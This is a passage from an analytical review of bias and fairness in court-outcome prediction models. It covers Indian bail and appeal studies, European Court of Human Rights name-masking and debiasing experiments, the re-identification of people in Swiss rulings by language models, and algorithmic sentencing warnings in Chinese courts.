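| Drugs | 0.054 |
| Overall | 0.237 |

These are large effects for changing a single word. With a gap of 0.48, a theft suspect with a 30% predicted chance of being denied bail under one name might have a 78% chance under the other.

Girhepuje and colleagues call their measure demographic parity, but they swap names within a case, which is a counterfactual test. The overall figure therefore does not mean that the model denied bail to Muslims 24 percentage points more often than to Hindus.

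The gaps also don't show which community a model favoured. The paper doesn't explain whether changes in favour of Hindus and Muslims cancelled out in the average. If the researchers averaged only the size of each change, a model whose predictions changed erratically with the names but favoured neither community would still have a large gap. Swapping Hindu names for other Hindu names would show how much of the gap comes from this instability.

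### Which community the model favoured

To find which group the bias favoured, the researchers tried several replacement names in each of a few cases and counted how often the prediction changed. They list 11 murder cases in which the model had predicted denial of bail. Hindu names changed the prediction to bail 69 times, and Muslim names 53 times. The researchers concluded that the model favoured Hindus in these cases.

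The dowry cases showed the opposite pattern. In three cases where the model had predicted bail, Hindu names changed the prediction to denial 22 times and Muslim names 13 times. Girhepuje and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate dowry offences with Hindus. A court could not correct both results by adjusting every prediction in favour of one community.

Both comparisons depend on how many Hindu and Muslim names the researchers tried, which the paper does not report. In any one murder case, at most 13 Hindu names and 9 Muslim names changed the prediction. If the researchers tried 13 Hindu and 9 Muslim names in every case, Hindu names changed the prediction in 69 of 143 attempts (48%) and Muslim names in 53 of 99 (54%). The model would then have favoured Muslims in the murder cases.

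Courts granted bail in about 62% of the HLDC orders, but the paper reports 36% for its sample. A random sample of 10,000 should be within about one percentage point of the full set. The sample may have come from a different selection of documents, or the researchers may have reversed the two labels. If the labels were reversed, the gaps would be the same size, but the model would have favoured the opposite community in both the murder and the dowry cases.

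Some of the keywords are also ambiguous. The paper's examples of Hindu names include Kishore, but "kishor" is the ordinary Hindi word for an adolescent. Indian law generally favours bail for juveniles, so the model may have been responding to age. A name could also belong to a victim or a witness, although the paper treats it as evidence of the accused's religion.

One of the paper's sample cases shows how much information the simplification lost. Its keywords include "Mohammad", "cow slaughter" and "animals", and its crime categories are murder and riot. The software seems to have classified the killing of a cow as murder, so the small gap in the murder category may partly reflect cases that weren't murders. Removing names such as "Mohammad" may also not be enough, because the keywords would still include "cow slaughter", an accusation that people in Uttar Pradesh often make against Muslims.

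If HLDC's masking had worked, the names would not have been in the text. Two members of the team had helped build HLDC, so they might have had access to unmasked documents, but the paper does not mention using any. Names such as Abdul and Salim have no common second meaning in Hindi that would explain why the makers might have left them off the lists.

The decision tree is also much cruder than the models a court might consider using. Its inputs are five keywords and two categories, and the paper does not report its accuracy. A model that uses the whole document might give less weight to one name, but it could also rely on more proxies. Researchers could test this by swapping the accused's name throughout the original court orders and running the full-text models on both versions.

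Girhepuje and colleagues state that their results "in no way indicate a bias in the judicial system of India". They suggest that the model may have learned more from Hindu cases because Hindus are the majority in Uttar Pradesh. Their experiment shows that a name can strongly affect the predictions of a simple model trained on court records, but the results are too unclear to establish which community the model would disadvantage.

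### GPT-3.5 on Supreme Court appeals

In *LLMs*, Vats, Zope and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 256 Supreme Court judgments from ILDC. They gave it two solved examples and the last 512 tokens of each judgment, with the final decision removed. Its macro F1 was 56.5%, compared with 69.1% for the best smaller model they had trained on ILDC. They chose 100 of the judgments so that the test would include laws connected with religion or gender, such as those on religious offences and dowry deaths.

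Vats and colleagues compared groups using Worst Class Influence, a measure from the FairLex benchmark on which a higher score is supposed to indicate more disparity. They present the scores of 0.75 for Muslims and 0.44 for Hindus as evidence of religious bias. Their evidence of bias against women comes from a different task, predicting which statutes apply to a case, where women scored 0.11 and men 0.06. In judgment prediction, the gender gap was reversed, with men scoring 0.60 and women 0.33.

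These scores are poor evidence of how the model treats people. Worst Class Influence reflects the share of a group's cases that have the outcome the model predicts worst. Suppose the model is worst at identifying successful appeals, and 75% of appeals in the Muslim group succeeded compared with 44% in the Hindu group. The scores would be 0.75 and 0.44 even if the model ignored religion.

The religious comparison is even harder to interpret because Vats and colleagues counted a case as Muslim if either the appellant or the respondent had a Muslim name. A prediction of dismissal is bad for a Muslim appellant but good for a Muslim respondent, so a single score for both is weak evidence of who benefits. The paper also doesn't report how many cases each religious group had, and a score of 0.75 could come from as few as four cases. The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to the Supreme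 Court's judgments as a whole.

The researchers used a list of surnames to identify Hindus and Muslims, although ILDC's makers said they had removed the parties' names. This cleaning did not prevent the researchers from sorting people by religion, either because enough names remained in the corpus or because they went back to the original judgments.

Vats and colleagues also counted gendered words in the language models' explanations. For statute prediction, the models used 2.62 male words for every female word, compared with 1.80 in explanations by legal experts. For judgment prediction the ratios were closer, at 6.87 for the models and 6.21 for the experts. A model that leaves women out of its explanations might mislead a judge about the facts, but these ratios do not show whether women get worse predictions.

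### Caste, region and a combined score

In *InSaAF*, Tripathi, Donakanti and colleagues (2024) avoided many of these problems by writing their own test cases. In each prompt, they combined one of 15 sections of the Indian Penal Code with a person and an action, and asked whether the law applied. For example, they asked whether the law on murder applies to a Marathi man who has planted a tree. They then changed only the person's identity, using 6 religions, 7 castes, 2 genders and 32 regional groups, which produced about 74,000 prompts.

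Their fairness score is the proportion of situations in which the model gives the same answer for every identity of a given type. A model can get a perfect score by answering "no" every time, and an early version of Llama 2 did almost exactly that. Because "no" is the right answer in about 93% of cases, its plain accuracy would also look good. The researchers therefore combined the fairness score with F1, which is low for a model that never correctly answers "yes":

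Legal Safety Score = 2 × fairness × F1 / (fairness + F1)

A fairness score of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.30 give a combined score of 0.45. The original Llama 2 scored close to zero because its F1 was very low, while the older Llama did better. A more general version of the formula lets users give extra weight to either fairness or F1.

The combined score is reasonable for rejecting a useless model, but it can hide unfairness. A model with a fairness score of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.90 gets 0.72, as does a model with those figures reversed, yet the first gives inconsistent answers to different groups in 40% of situations. A court should look at the two figures separately. It would also need to know which groups the inconsistent answers harmed, which neither figure shows.

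The fairness scores for caste, gender and region also cannot be compared directly. A model that made random errors on 2% of prompts, whatever the person's identity, would give the same answer for both genders about 96% of the time, but for all 32 regional groups only about 52% of the time. It would appear much more biased by region than by gender only because there are more regional groups.

The researchers also tried to reduce the bias by further training two versions of each model, one on prompts that included identities and the other on prompts that replaced the person's name with "X" and left out the identity. The second approach follows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing fair rules without knowing one's own place in society. Both versions improved the combined score by similar amounts, so hiding identities had no clear advantage.

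In this dataset, the correct answer never depends on who the person is, so training on identities teaches the model to ignore them. Outcomes in court records may depend on identity, so the same training method could teach a bail model to imitate discrimination.

Tripathi and colleagues include caste, which the other two tests left out. They point out that few recorded cases involve tribal and remote caste groups, so models trained on real cases may learn little about them. The task in their test is to determine whether a law covers an invented action, which is much simpler than predicting a court's decision. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and discourage using the models for legal work without human supervision.

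Two projects from 2025 provide other material for testing bail models. *IBPS* introduced more than 150,000 High Court bail cases, with details such as the applicant's health, criminal record and time already spent in custody. If researchers could also identify applicants' religion or caste, they could compare people with similar records instead of relying on raw group averages. *Judging by Appearances?* examined models that receive both text and images, by pairing Indian case documents with labelled photographs from the Illinois prison system. Removing names would not hide what a photograph shows. But American photographs are a poor way to test for caste or religious bias in India, because the visible signs of those identities are different.

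### Whether the judges themselves are biased

Girhepuje and colleagues cite a study by Ash and colleagues as showing in-group bias in the district courts. This is misleading, because a 2021 version of that study already reported near-zero effects for gender and religion.

Later versions differ in emphasis, which may explain some of the confusion. In a 2023 working paper, Ash and colleagues reported limited bias during Ramadan and among people with rare surnames. Judges were about two percentage points more likely to acquit defendants of their own religion during Ramadan, although this result was only marginally significant. Ash and colleagues do not mention Ramadan in the abstract of the version published in 2025, where they report no religious or gender bias on average when the defendant and the victim belonged to different groups.

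The average effect is small. The working paper rules out an effect larger than about 0.6 percentage points, while studies with similar methods in other countries have often found effects of 5 to 20 points. But Ash and colleagues studied acquittals and convictions, so their results do not directly show how judges decide on bail. They also caution that police might arrest or charge Muslims disproportionately before a judge sees the case.

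An average can also mask differences between judges. Yoresh and Zou (2026), in *The Lifecycle of Judicial Bias*, used the same court data to estimate how much each judge favours defendants of the judge's own religion, then ranked the judges from least to most favourable. Within the same court, moving from the judge a quarter of the way up the ranking to the one three-quarters of the way up raised a same-religion defendant's relative chance of acquittal by 7.5 percentage points, or 45% of the average acquittal rate.

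Chance can explain some of the spread in any such ranking, because each judge decides a limited number of cases. But Yoresh and Zou also found that judges' experiences changed how they decided. Judges who lived through Hindu-Muslim riots near their courts in their first five years of service later acquitted defendants of their own religion 17.5% more often. Those who had worked with colleagues of another religion in those years showed no such effect. After a strongly biased colleague arrived, judges became 3.2 percentage points less likely to acquit defendants of other religions.

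Bharti and Roy, in *The early origins of judicial stringency in bail decisions*, found that judges exposed to communal violence before the age of seven were 16% more likely than the average judge to deny bail. According to Yoresh and Zou, these judges served in Uttar Pradesh, the state that HLDC covers. The finding concerns how strict the judges were, not whether they favoured one community, but it still means that a bail model may learn from decisions that depended partly on the judge's childhood.

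### Why a model can be biased when judges are not, and the reverse

A model can be biased even if judges treat similar cases alike, because the cases may differ between groups. Suppose judges deny bail in 70% of cases involving one serious charge and in 30% of all others, regardless of religion. If 40 of 100 Muslim applicants face the serious charge, judges will deny bail to 46. If 10 of 100 Hindu applicants face it, judges will deny bail to 34.

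When a model is given both the name and the charge, the name doesn't improve its predictions. Without the charge, the name becomes useful, and the model will predict denial more often for Muslims. A decision tree given only five keywords and two rough crime categories could easily do this. It would then give a Muslim accused of a minor offence a worse prediction than a Hindu accused of the same offence, even though the judges had treated Muslims and Hindus in that position equally.

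*Islamophobia and Judicial Mitigation* examined Patna High Court cases from 2009 to 2019, using software to infer religion and caste from names. It found that Muslims were overrepresented, relative to their share of the population, in certain criminal cases related to marriage and personal law. A model trained on these cases might learn to associate Muslim names with those offences, even in unrelated cases.

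A model can also learn a bias that all judges share, and Ash and colleagues' method cannot detect such a bias. If a name appears in only a few training cases, the model may also treat a coincidence in those cases as a general pattern.

The reverse can happen when the biases of different judges cancel out. Suppose two judges each decide bail for 100 Hindu and 100 Muslim applicants with similar cases. The first grants bail to 70 of the Hindus and 50 of the Muslims, and the second to 50 of the Hindus and 70 of the Muslims. Each group's overall success rate is 60%. A model that is not given the judge's identity would assign both groups the same probability of bail, so it would satisfy demographic parity even though both judges discriminate.

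In that situation, showing the judges the prediction might make their decisions fairer if they followed it. Showing them predictions from the decision tree in the Hindi bail study might introduce a bias that they did not have. A court would need to test both its model and its judges to know which effect was more likely.

Ash and colleagues built software that infers religion and gender from Indian names with over 97% accuracy. HLDC's documents came from a public court website, so researchers could return to the original bail orders, infer the applicants' religion and gender, and compare a model's errors across groups and judges. Caste would be harder to infer, because one caste can have several surnames and people of many castes can share a surname.

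## European Court of Human Rights cases: what changes when identities are hidden

ILDC omits names, but its makers did not measure what difference this made. Other researchers have measured it with cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court first checks that a complaint against a state is admissible, meaning that it meets formal conditions such as time limits. It then decides whether the state violated any article of the European Convention on Human Rights, such as Article 3, which bans torture.

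Researchers like this court's cases because they are public and follow a regular structure, so software can easily separate the facts from the legal reasoning. The cases also include people's real names, so researchers can compare the same case with and without the names. However, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* that court staff finalise the facts section only after the outcome is known, which makes it an imperfect substitute for text written before the decision.

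### Masking names in the facts

Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, trained several models on the facts of 7,100 cases to predict whether the court had found any violation. They tested the models on 2,998 cases decided from 2014 to 2018. Then they used software to find names and other entities in the text and replaced each with a tag for its type, so that "Kharkiv" became "LOCATION". They trained and tested the models again on this masked version. The macro F1 scores were:

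| Model | Original text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Word and phrase counts | 71.8% | 70.9% |
| Recurrent network with attention | 79.5% | 78.9% |
| Hierarchical attention network | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Hierarchical BERT | 82.0% | 80.1% |

Masking identities lowered the three neural models' scores by between 0.3 and 1.9 points. Only the drop for hierarchical BERT, which reads each fact separately and then combines the results, is clearly larger than the variation between training runs. Chalkidis and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was biased. They also found that, in a case about police officers who beat a man for several hours, the hierarchical attention network gave high weight to "concussion" and "bruises", but also to "Kharkiv" and the name of the local police station.

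The small drops show that the models can predict nearly as well without names, but the models may still have relied on identity. If the masked text still describes a procedure peculiar to Ukraine, a retrained model can use that in place of "Kharkiv", and its score will barely change. Masking names also leaves words such as "he" and "she" in the text, so it was a poor test of whether the models relied on gender.

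A larger drop in scores would not prove bias either, because software of this kind also finds organisations and dates, some of which matter legally. Dates can show how long someone was detained, for example, which may decide the case. The researchers reported only overall scores. To find out whether masking made the predictions fairer, they would have had to compare groups of applicants before and after masking.

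### Predicting from the judges' surnames

A different experiment kept only the names. It arose from a dispute over the 2016 model by Aletras and colleagues, which correctly predicted the outcome in 79% of 584 cases. According to *The Judge Variable*, critics including Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling got lower accuracy when they applied similar methods to larger datasets.

These three researchers trained a separate model for each of nine Convention articles, using equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models predicted the outcome correctly from the text of the cases 75% of the time on average. When the researchers trained them on earlier cases and tested them on later ones, average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%. When they gave the models only the surnames of the judges who had heard each case, average accuracy was still 65%.

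The judges' surnames also reveal which state the case is against, because one of the seven judges in a chamber is always the judge elected for that state. Suppose the court finds a violation in 80 of 100 cases against state A and in 30 of 100 against state B. A model given the surname of A's judge will predict a violation, and one given the surname of B's judge will predict none. It will be right in 150 of 200 cases, or 75%, even if no judge has any personal leaning. Accurate prediction from surnames therefore does not by itself show that the result depends heavily on who the judges are, which is what ILDC's legal advisers believed about India.

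Judges' surnames also indicate roughly when the court decided a case, because each judge serves a single nine-year term. To isolate the influence of individual judges, researchers would have to compare cases brought against the same state in the same years but heard by different judges.

Deleting the judges' names would remove one clue to which state the case is against but leave many others. In the text-based model for Article 2, the right to life, "Chechen Republic" was among the phrases most strongly associated with a violation, while "Bosnia and Herzegovina" was associated with no violation.

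### Suppressing words that predict for the wrong reason

Details other than names can also predict an outcome without being legal reasons for it. Santosh and colleagues looked for such details in the 2019 dataset and found a serious flaw. About 2,600 of its 7,100 training cases are complaints that the court rejected as inadmissible, which the dataset labels "no violation". The facts in these cases nearly always open with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In admissible cases, this information is in another section, which the dataset leaves out, so a model can use the opening sentence to predict "no violation".

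The word "represented" in that standard sentence was therefore a strong clue to the outcome. When the researchers inserted it into the facts of a case where the court had found a violation, the models switched their prediction. Paragraph numbers were another clue, because they start lower in inadmissible cases. When the researchers deleted the numbers from the test cases, the macro F1 of a model trained with them fell from 81.2% to 51.2%, about the level of guessing.

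This also weakens the masking experiment, because replacing names with tags leaves the word "represented" in the text. A model could therefore keep much of its score without using either the names or the merits of the case.

As the first step in their remedy, the researchers trained simple decision trees to predict the outcome from the words in the facts, removed the words the trees had used, and trained new trees on the rest. After several rounds, they gave the list of removed words to a legal expert on the court, who separated the words with real legal meaning from the distractions. This took the expert far less time than marking up hundreds of cases. The researchers added two distractions that are not single words, the state and the length of the facts.

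Next they trained the prediction model to do without this information. One part of the model, the encoder, turns the text into numbers, and another part predicts the outcome from them. The researchers attached extra networks that try to guess the state, the length and the suspicious words from the same numbers. Each network has a loss, which measures how wrong it is, and the encoder learns to reduce this total:

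total = outcome loss − λ₁ × state loss − λ₂ × length loss − λ₃ × word loss

The minus signs lower the encoder's total loss when the extra networks predict badly, and the λ values set how much this counts. If the outcome loss is 0.40, the state loss is 1.0 and λ₁ is 0.1, the state term lowers the total to 0.30. If the encoder hides the state better and the state loss rises to 2.0, the total falls to 0.20. The extra networks keep learning to predict better, so the encoder has to keep removing the information they use.

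Finally, the researchers measured whether the model now relied on the paragraphs that a lawyer would consider relevant. They scored each paragraph by its influence on the prediction. If an expert had marked ten paragraphs in a case, they took the model's ten highest-scoring ones and counted how many were the same. Four matches would give 40%. The table shows the results for two tasks, predicting whether there was any violation and predicting which articles the state had violated:

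| | Agreement, any violation | Agreement, which articles | Macro F1, any violation | Macro F1, which articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs chosen at random | 28.2% | 36.7% | | |
| Original model | 29.7% | 40.1% | 81.2% | 58.8% |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 31.5% | 41.9% | 82.7% | 58.4% |
| State, length and words also suppressed | 34.5% | 46.0% | 81.5% | 58.1% |

On the simpler task, the original model scored over 80% on prediction, but its agreement with the expert was hardly better than chance. Suppressing the distractions improved agreement by three to four points beyond what removing the paragraph numbers had achieved, and barely lowered F1. Each agreement figure comes from only 50 cases, but statistical tests suggest that these two improvements are not due to chance. Even so, more than half of the paragraphs that most influenced the best model were ones the expert had not marked.

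The method depends on what the expert considers irrelevant, and treating the respondent state as irrelevant is debatable. A judge should not rule against a government because of its reputation, but the court sees some problems, such as overcrowded prisons, repeatedly in particular countries, and its earlier judgments about them are legitimate precedents. A model that cannot identify the country may also miss these recurring problems. When the researchers suppressed only the state, macro F1 for predicting the violated articles fell by about two points, to 56.4%.

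### Which applicants get worse predictions

Better agreement with lawyers doesn't establish that a model works equally well for everyone. *FairLex*, the benchmark whose Worst Class Influence measure was used in the GPT-3.5 study of Indian appeals, compared groups of applicants on the task of predicting violated articles:

| Group | Share of training cases with known group | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
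| Against Central and Eastern European states | 80% | 70.2% |
| Against other states | 20% | 48.7% |
| Men | 77% | 54.4% |
| Women | 23% | 60.6% |
| Aged 35 or under | 14% | 46.2% |
| Middle age group | 68% | 59.7% |
| Over 65 | 18% | 56.5% |

The gap of 21.5 points between groups of states is the largest. The model had seen far fewer cases against the other states, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because it did better for women than for men with less than a third as many cases. The mix of outcomes differed as well. The outcome that the model predicted worst made up 57% of test cases against the other states and only 7% of those against Central and Eastern European ones. (The text of the paper gives the gender gap as 16.2 points, but the scores it lists differ by 6.2.)

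These scores also don't show whom the errors hurt. A model could score badly on young applicants by wrongly predicting that they would lose or that they would win.

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, repeated the comparison with eight general-purpose language models. For each attribute, the table gives the average macro F1 across groups, followed by the score of the worst-served group:

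| Model | State | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 58.6% / 49.6% | 68.4% / 67.0% | 61.5% / 51.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.2% / 53.8% | 67.3% / 64.9% | 63.4% / 52.9% |
| o4-mini | 52.6% / 42.0% | 63.8% / 62.1% | 58.9% / 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.8% / 48.1% | 59.3% / 59.0% | 52.9% / 41.7% |
| LLaMA 8B | 24.8% / 22.4% | 26.0% / 25.8% | 24.2% / 22.7% |

The models are all more than a year old, but the pattern resembles the one in FairLex, with small differences by gender and much larger ones by state and age. There are only two groups of states, so the gap between them is twice the difference between the average and the worst score, or 18 points for Claude 4 and about 21 for o4-mini. Very different models score worse on the same groups, so the cause probably lies at least partly in the cases.

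HALF also converts these results into a fairness score from 0 to 1, on which the weakest models do best. The three LLaMA models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.28 for Claude 4. Mekky and colleagues suggest that better legal reasoning may make a model more sensitive to who the applicant is. A simpler explanation is that a model with an F1 below 25% does badly for every group, which leaves little room for a gap between groups. A court that chose a model by this score would therefore get one that is wrong about most applicants, whatever their group.

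### Trying to hide group differences inside the model

If masking words leaves too many proxies, developers can try to hide group information in the model's internal numbers instead, as Santosh and colleagues did with the state. FairLex tested this method, called adversarial removal, separately for state, gender and age. It also tested group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which does the opposite of hiding: it uses the group labels during training to give more weight to whichever group the model currently serves worst. The average and worst-group scores were:

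| Training method | State | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.2% / 44.9% | 57.5% / 54.4% | 54.1% / 46.2% |
| Adversarial removal | 53.8% / 47.9% | 54.6% / 51.5% | 48.9% / 40.6% |
| Group DRO | 55.0% / 49.8% | 56.3% / 55.0% | 52.6% / 44.3% |

Hiding the state narrowed the gap between states. Hiding gender left the gender gap unchanged and made predictions worse for both men and women, and hiding age lowered the worst-scoring age group's score by more than five points. Group DRO did better than hiding for all three attributes, but it also failed to help the worst-scoring age group. The standard scores for the state imply a gap of about 17 points, smaller than the 21.5 reported elsewhere in the same paper, so it is uncertain how much the state gap narrowed. Across all its datasets, *FairLex* found no method that reliably reduced disparities.

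El Kacemi and colleagues tried a less direct approach in 2026. Their method, abbreviated SCM, is based on the stereotype content model, a theory from psychology (the same letters often stand for "structural causal model", which is unrelated). The theory holds that people judge social groups mainly by how warm and how competent they seem. The researchers took 38 pairs of opposites, half about warmth and half about competence, and penalised the model during training whenever it represented the two words in a pair too similarly:

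penalty = max(0, cosine similarity + 0.5)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two representations point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A pair with a similarity of 0.2 adds a penalty of 0.7, and a pair at −0.5 or below adds nothing. Separating these words was meant to disrupt the stereotypes attached to them without requiring a list of the groups affected.

The method did not meaningfully reduce the gaps. Averaged over five training runs, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender and fell from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity. The researchers had decided in advance that only a reduction of at least 0.05 would matter in practice. The equalised odds gap fell slightly for gender and rose slightly for ethnicity. A more conventional version, which contrasted pairs such as "man" and "woman", did not reduce the gender gap either.

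The method made the model's explanations worse. To test them, the researchers kept only the 5% of tokens that an explanation ranked as most important and masked the rest. If those tokens drove the prediction, masking the rest should barely change it. The prediction changed by 0.128 on average for the standard model and by 0.170 for the altered one. Pairing the same words at random had a similar effect, so the damage was not specific to warmth or competence.

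In this experiment, the explanations changed noticeably while the gaps between groups stayed the same. A judge relying only on the explanations to catch bias would therefore have learned nothing about fairness.

### Recovering a masked name

Courts and researchers also remove names to protect privacy, which is a separate aim from reducing bias. A model trained on anonymized judgments can still make biased predictions. Masking names in a research copy of a Strasbourg judgment may reduce bias, but it does little for the applicant's privacy, because anyone can search the court's public database for a distinctive sentence and find the original with the name in it.

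Swiss courts mask names before publishing rulings, but someone might still recover a name from news reports. In an invented example, a ruling states that "A.", a dentist, received a ten-year sentence for poisoning a business partner in the spring of 2014. One newspaper reported the sentence and the name of the village. Another reported that the village's only dental practice had closed that April. An article published years earlier, when the practice opened, named its owner. A reader could identify A. only by combining all three articles.

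*Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) tested whether language models could identify people in anonymised rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The court checked the models' guesses, since only it knew the answers. Among 7,673 rulings from 2019, the models identified one person. The models that found this person were small, so the result offers limited reassurance about larger ones. The researchers gave GPT-4 only 50 of the rulings, and it declined to guess names, so its ability to identify people remains largely untested.

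The researchers then took seven rulings in which they had already identified the person by hand. They collected roughly 100 related newspaper articles per ruling, mixed them with 1,000 unrelated ones, and used software to find the most relevant passages for each case. With these passages, GPT-4 identified five of the seven people and GPT-3.5 identified four. This shows that a model can link a ruling to a person once the right articles are available. It doesn't show how many Swiss rulings are at risk, because the researchers chose cases they knew they could solve.

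Models could also recognise well-known people without being given any articles. Given the opening of a Wikipedia biography with the name masked, GPT-4 produced at least part of the right name 71% of the time. Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the risk for most rulings was minimal "for now". Current models are stronger and can search for articles themselves, so courts should not rely on the figure of one in 7,673. The researchers recommended that courts regularly run such attacks on their own rulings before publishing them.

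Recovering hidden identities doesn't always require a language model. In earlier work, researchers identified companies in Swiss rulings by extracting project numbers and looking them up in a public database of government contracts.

Hiding an applicant's name doesn't rule out bias, because a model can still treat the applicant differently if the text reveals a region, an approximate age or a community.

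Better anonymisation can still help research on bias by making courts more willing to publish rulings that outsiders could not otherwise check for unequal treatment. According to Nyffenegger and colleagues, German courts published barely 1% of their rulings in 2021, perhaps partly because they feared liability for revealing identities.

### Why an audit needs the information that masking removes

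Comparing groups requires knowing which group each case belongs to. The court records the defendant state separately from the text of the case, so FairLex had this information for all 9,000 training cases. The researchers inferred the applicant's gender from pronouns and other gendered words in the facts, and age from the applicant's year of birth. Gender remained unknown in 37% of training cases and age in 30%. FairLex left such cases out of its comparisons, so the measured gaps between groups will be wrong if those cases differ from the rest.

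Thorough anonymisation would also remove years of birth and pronouns. The model might still infer an applicant's age from mentions of school or a pension, but an auditor could no longer reliably check whether it treated young applicants worse.

Ethnicity is even harder to identify. El Kacemi and colleagues put 136 cases in the minority group when they searched for words such as "Roma" and "Kurdish", but only 59 when they used name-finding software instead. Their method for narrowing the gap failed under both definitions of the group, and a court measuring the gap would get a result that depended partly on the choice of software.

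Courts can avoid much of this by holding the labels separately. A court could record each party's gender and age group, and their ethnicity where the law allows and the person agrees, in a table linked to the case only by a number. The model would receive only the masked text. An official would then match its predictions to the table and give auditors the error rates for each group. The same table would let the court check its own judges' decisions, which masking the text otherwise makes difficult. If an audit found a gap between groups, developers could use the labels in training, as group DRO does, without giving them to the model when it predicts new cases.

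A leak of the table could expose what the court had masked. Even totals can reveal individual outcomes. If an audit reports that all three Roma applicants from one district lost, anyone who knows one of them can tell how that person's case ended. Officials would therefore have to withhold figures for very small groups or combine several years of cases.

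## Chinese courts: sentencing prediction, deviation warnings and a fairness test of language models

Researchers built the models described so far for experiments, but Chinese courts have used related software in live cases to retrieve similar judgments, suggest sentences and warn when a draft judgment departs from earlier ones. The warnings most directly raise the question of whether the software displaces judges, because they can go to a judge's superiors.

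### How a draft sentence triggers a warning

The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, requires judges to search for similar cases before they rule, according to China Justice Observer. Jiang and Sun (2024), in *司法正义的区差规律*, a study of regional differences in sentencing, note that guidance from 2020 limits this search to judgments of the top court and of courts in the same province. They also found that judges in richer areas treat crimes involving the same sum of money as less harmful. Comparing cases within one province leaves such differences between provinces in place.

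Some courts also use software that predicts the decision from similar cases and compares the judge's draft with it, according to *被敞视的法官* (Fan, 2024), a study of how digital courts expose judges to constant supervision. If the draft differs substantially from the prediction, the software issues a warning that helps court presidents and division heads supervise the judge. The Diplomat (2019) reported that the warning went to the judge's superiors and that courts used it mainly for criminal sentences. After a warning, the judge must justify the difference to the court's leaders before proceeding, according to *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026), which summarises fieldwork on Chinese courts. Some platforms also propose a correction.

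For *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a study of unusual sentences, researchers trained a neural network on 460,486 records from China's national judgment website. The network predicted the sentence in each case, and a coefficient flagged sentences that were far from the prediction. Legal experts analysed two flagged cases, which is too few to show how often the flags are right.

Suppose similar thefts led to sentences of 8 to 12 months, and a judge drafts a 4-month sentence because the defendant stole medicine for a sick child. Software that uses only the offence, the amount stolen, any surrender to the police and the defendant's record will flag the draft. It would give the same warning if a bribed judge had drafted the 4-month sentence, so someone has to read the file to tell the two cases apart.

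### Documented use and official claims

The director of the information centre at China's top court says AI has a role in every verdict, Stephen Chen reports in the South China Morning Post. Chen also reports a claim that AI has cut judges' workload by more than a third. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports the court's claim that its system learns from 100,000 cases a day and looks for wrong decisions and corruption. The statement about verdicts could be true even if the software only sorted the file or transcribed the hearing.

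Fan reports that at the end of 2021, the systems of 3,256 courts could automatically send judges similar cases, and those of 3,191 could help write the search report. The tools were thus widely available, but the figures do not measure how often judges used them, and they do not cover deviation warnings. Fan's examples of warnings are local. A supervision system in Shanghai has 23 points at which a direct comparison can trigger a warning, and an anti-corruption system in the city of Taizhou has 60 risk indicators with red, yellow and blue alerts. Many such alerts concern procedure rather than the outcome.

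Luo gives the fullest account of what judges must do after a warning, but doesn't say how many courts require it. The fieldwork also covered software that drafts whole judgments, which Luo calls experimental but fast-growing. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province said the software offered "multiple-choice justice". Similar-case retrieval is well documented across the country, but the evidence on outcome warnings comes from particular courts.

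### Sentence suggestions in Shanghai

Shanghai's "206" system, used by prosecutors and judges, recommends sentences based on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) analysed data from the city's prosecution service and found that cases handled with the system took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it.

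The difference of about ten percentage points may mean the software improved the recommendations. But prosecutors may also have used it more in simple cases, where judges tend to agree with them anyway, or judges may have accepted a recommendation because the same software showed them a similar figure. Wu and Lin found that prosecutors who saw the system's number first found it very hard to depart from. Prosecutors may also show the prediction to defendants when negotiating a guilty plea, while defence lawyers have no access to the system and often do not know that anyone is using it.

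*上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, a tender document from the Shanghai High People's Court, describes software that the city's courts have since ordered. The software is to suggest sentences for three offences: dangerous driving, obstructing officials and assaulting police officers. For dangerous driving, it would consider the driver's blood alcohol, responsibility for any accident, past offences and guilty plea, and suggest a range consistent with the prosecutor's recommendation. If that recommendation came from the 206 system, the judge would see two figures that only appear independent. For the other two offences, the software would also warn of the risk of a public reaction, which is not an obvious legal ground for a longer or shorter sentence.

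The same tender specifies a similar-case tool that discards any case with a similarity score below 70, and 11 models to even out fines, probation and other penalties for particular crimes. It describes what the court wanted to buy, so it is not evidence that judges use these functions. It also shows that Shanghai's "digital court" programme began in 2023 with supervision, by flagging defects in cases, and that the court now wants to extend it to helping judges.

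### What the top court's rules protect

In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued a nationwide policy, *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Article 5 forbids AI to decide in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges make the decisions and bear responsibility for them, and users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

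Article 10, however, supports deviation warnings as a tool of court management, and Article 5 allows AI output to be used as a reference in the supervision of judges. The right to refuse assistance may therefore protect judges less than it seems to. A judge can ignore a suggested sentence, but when a warning goes to the court president, the right to refuse it belongs to the president as the user.

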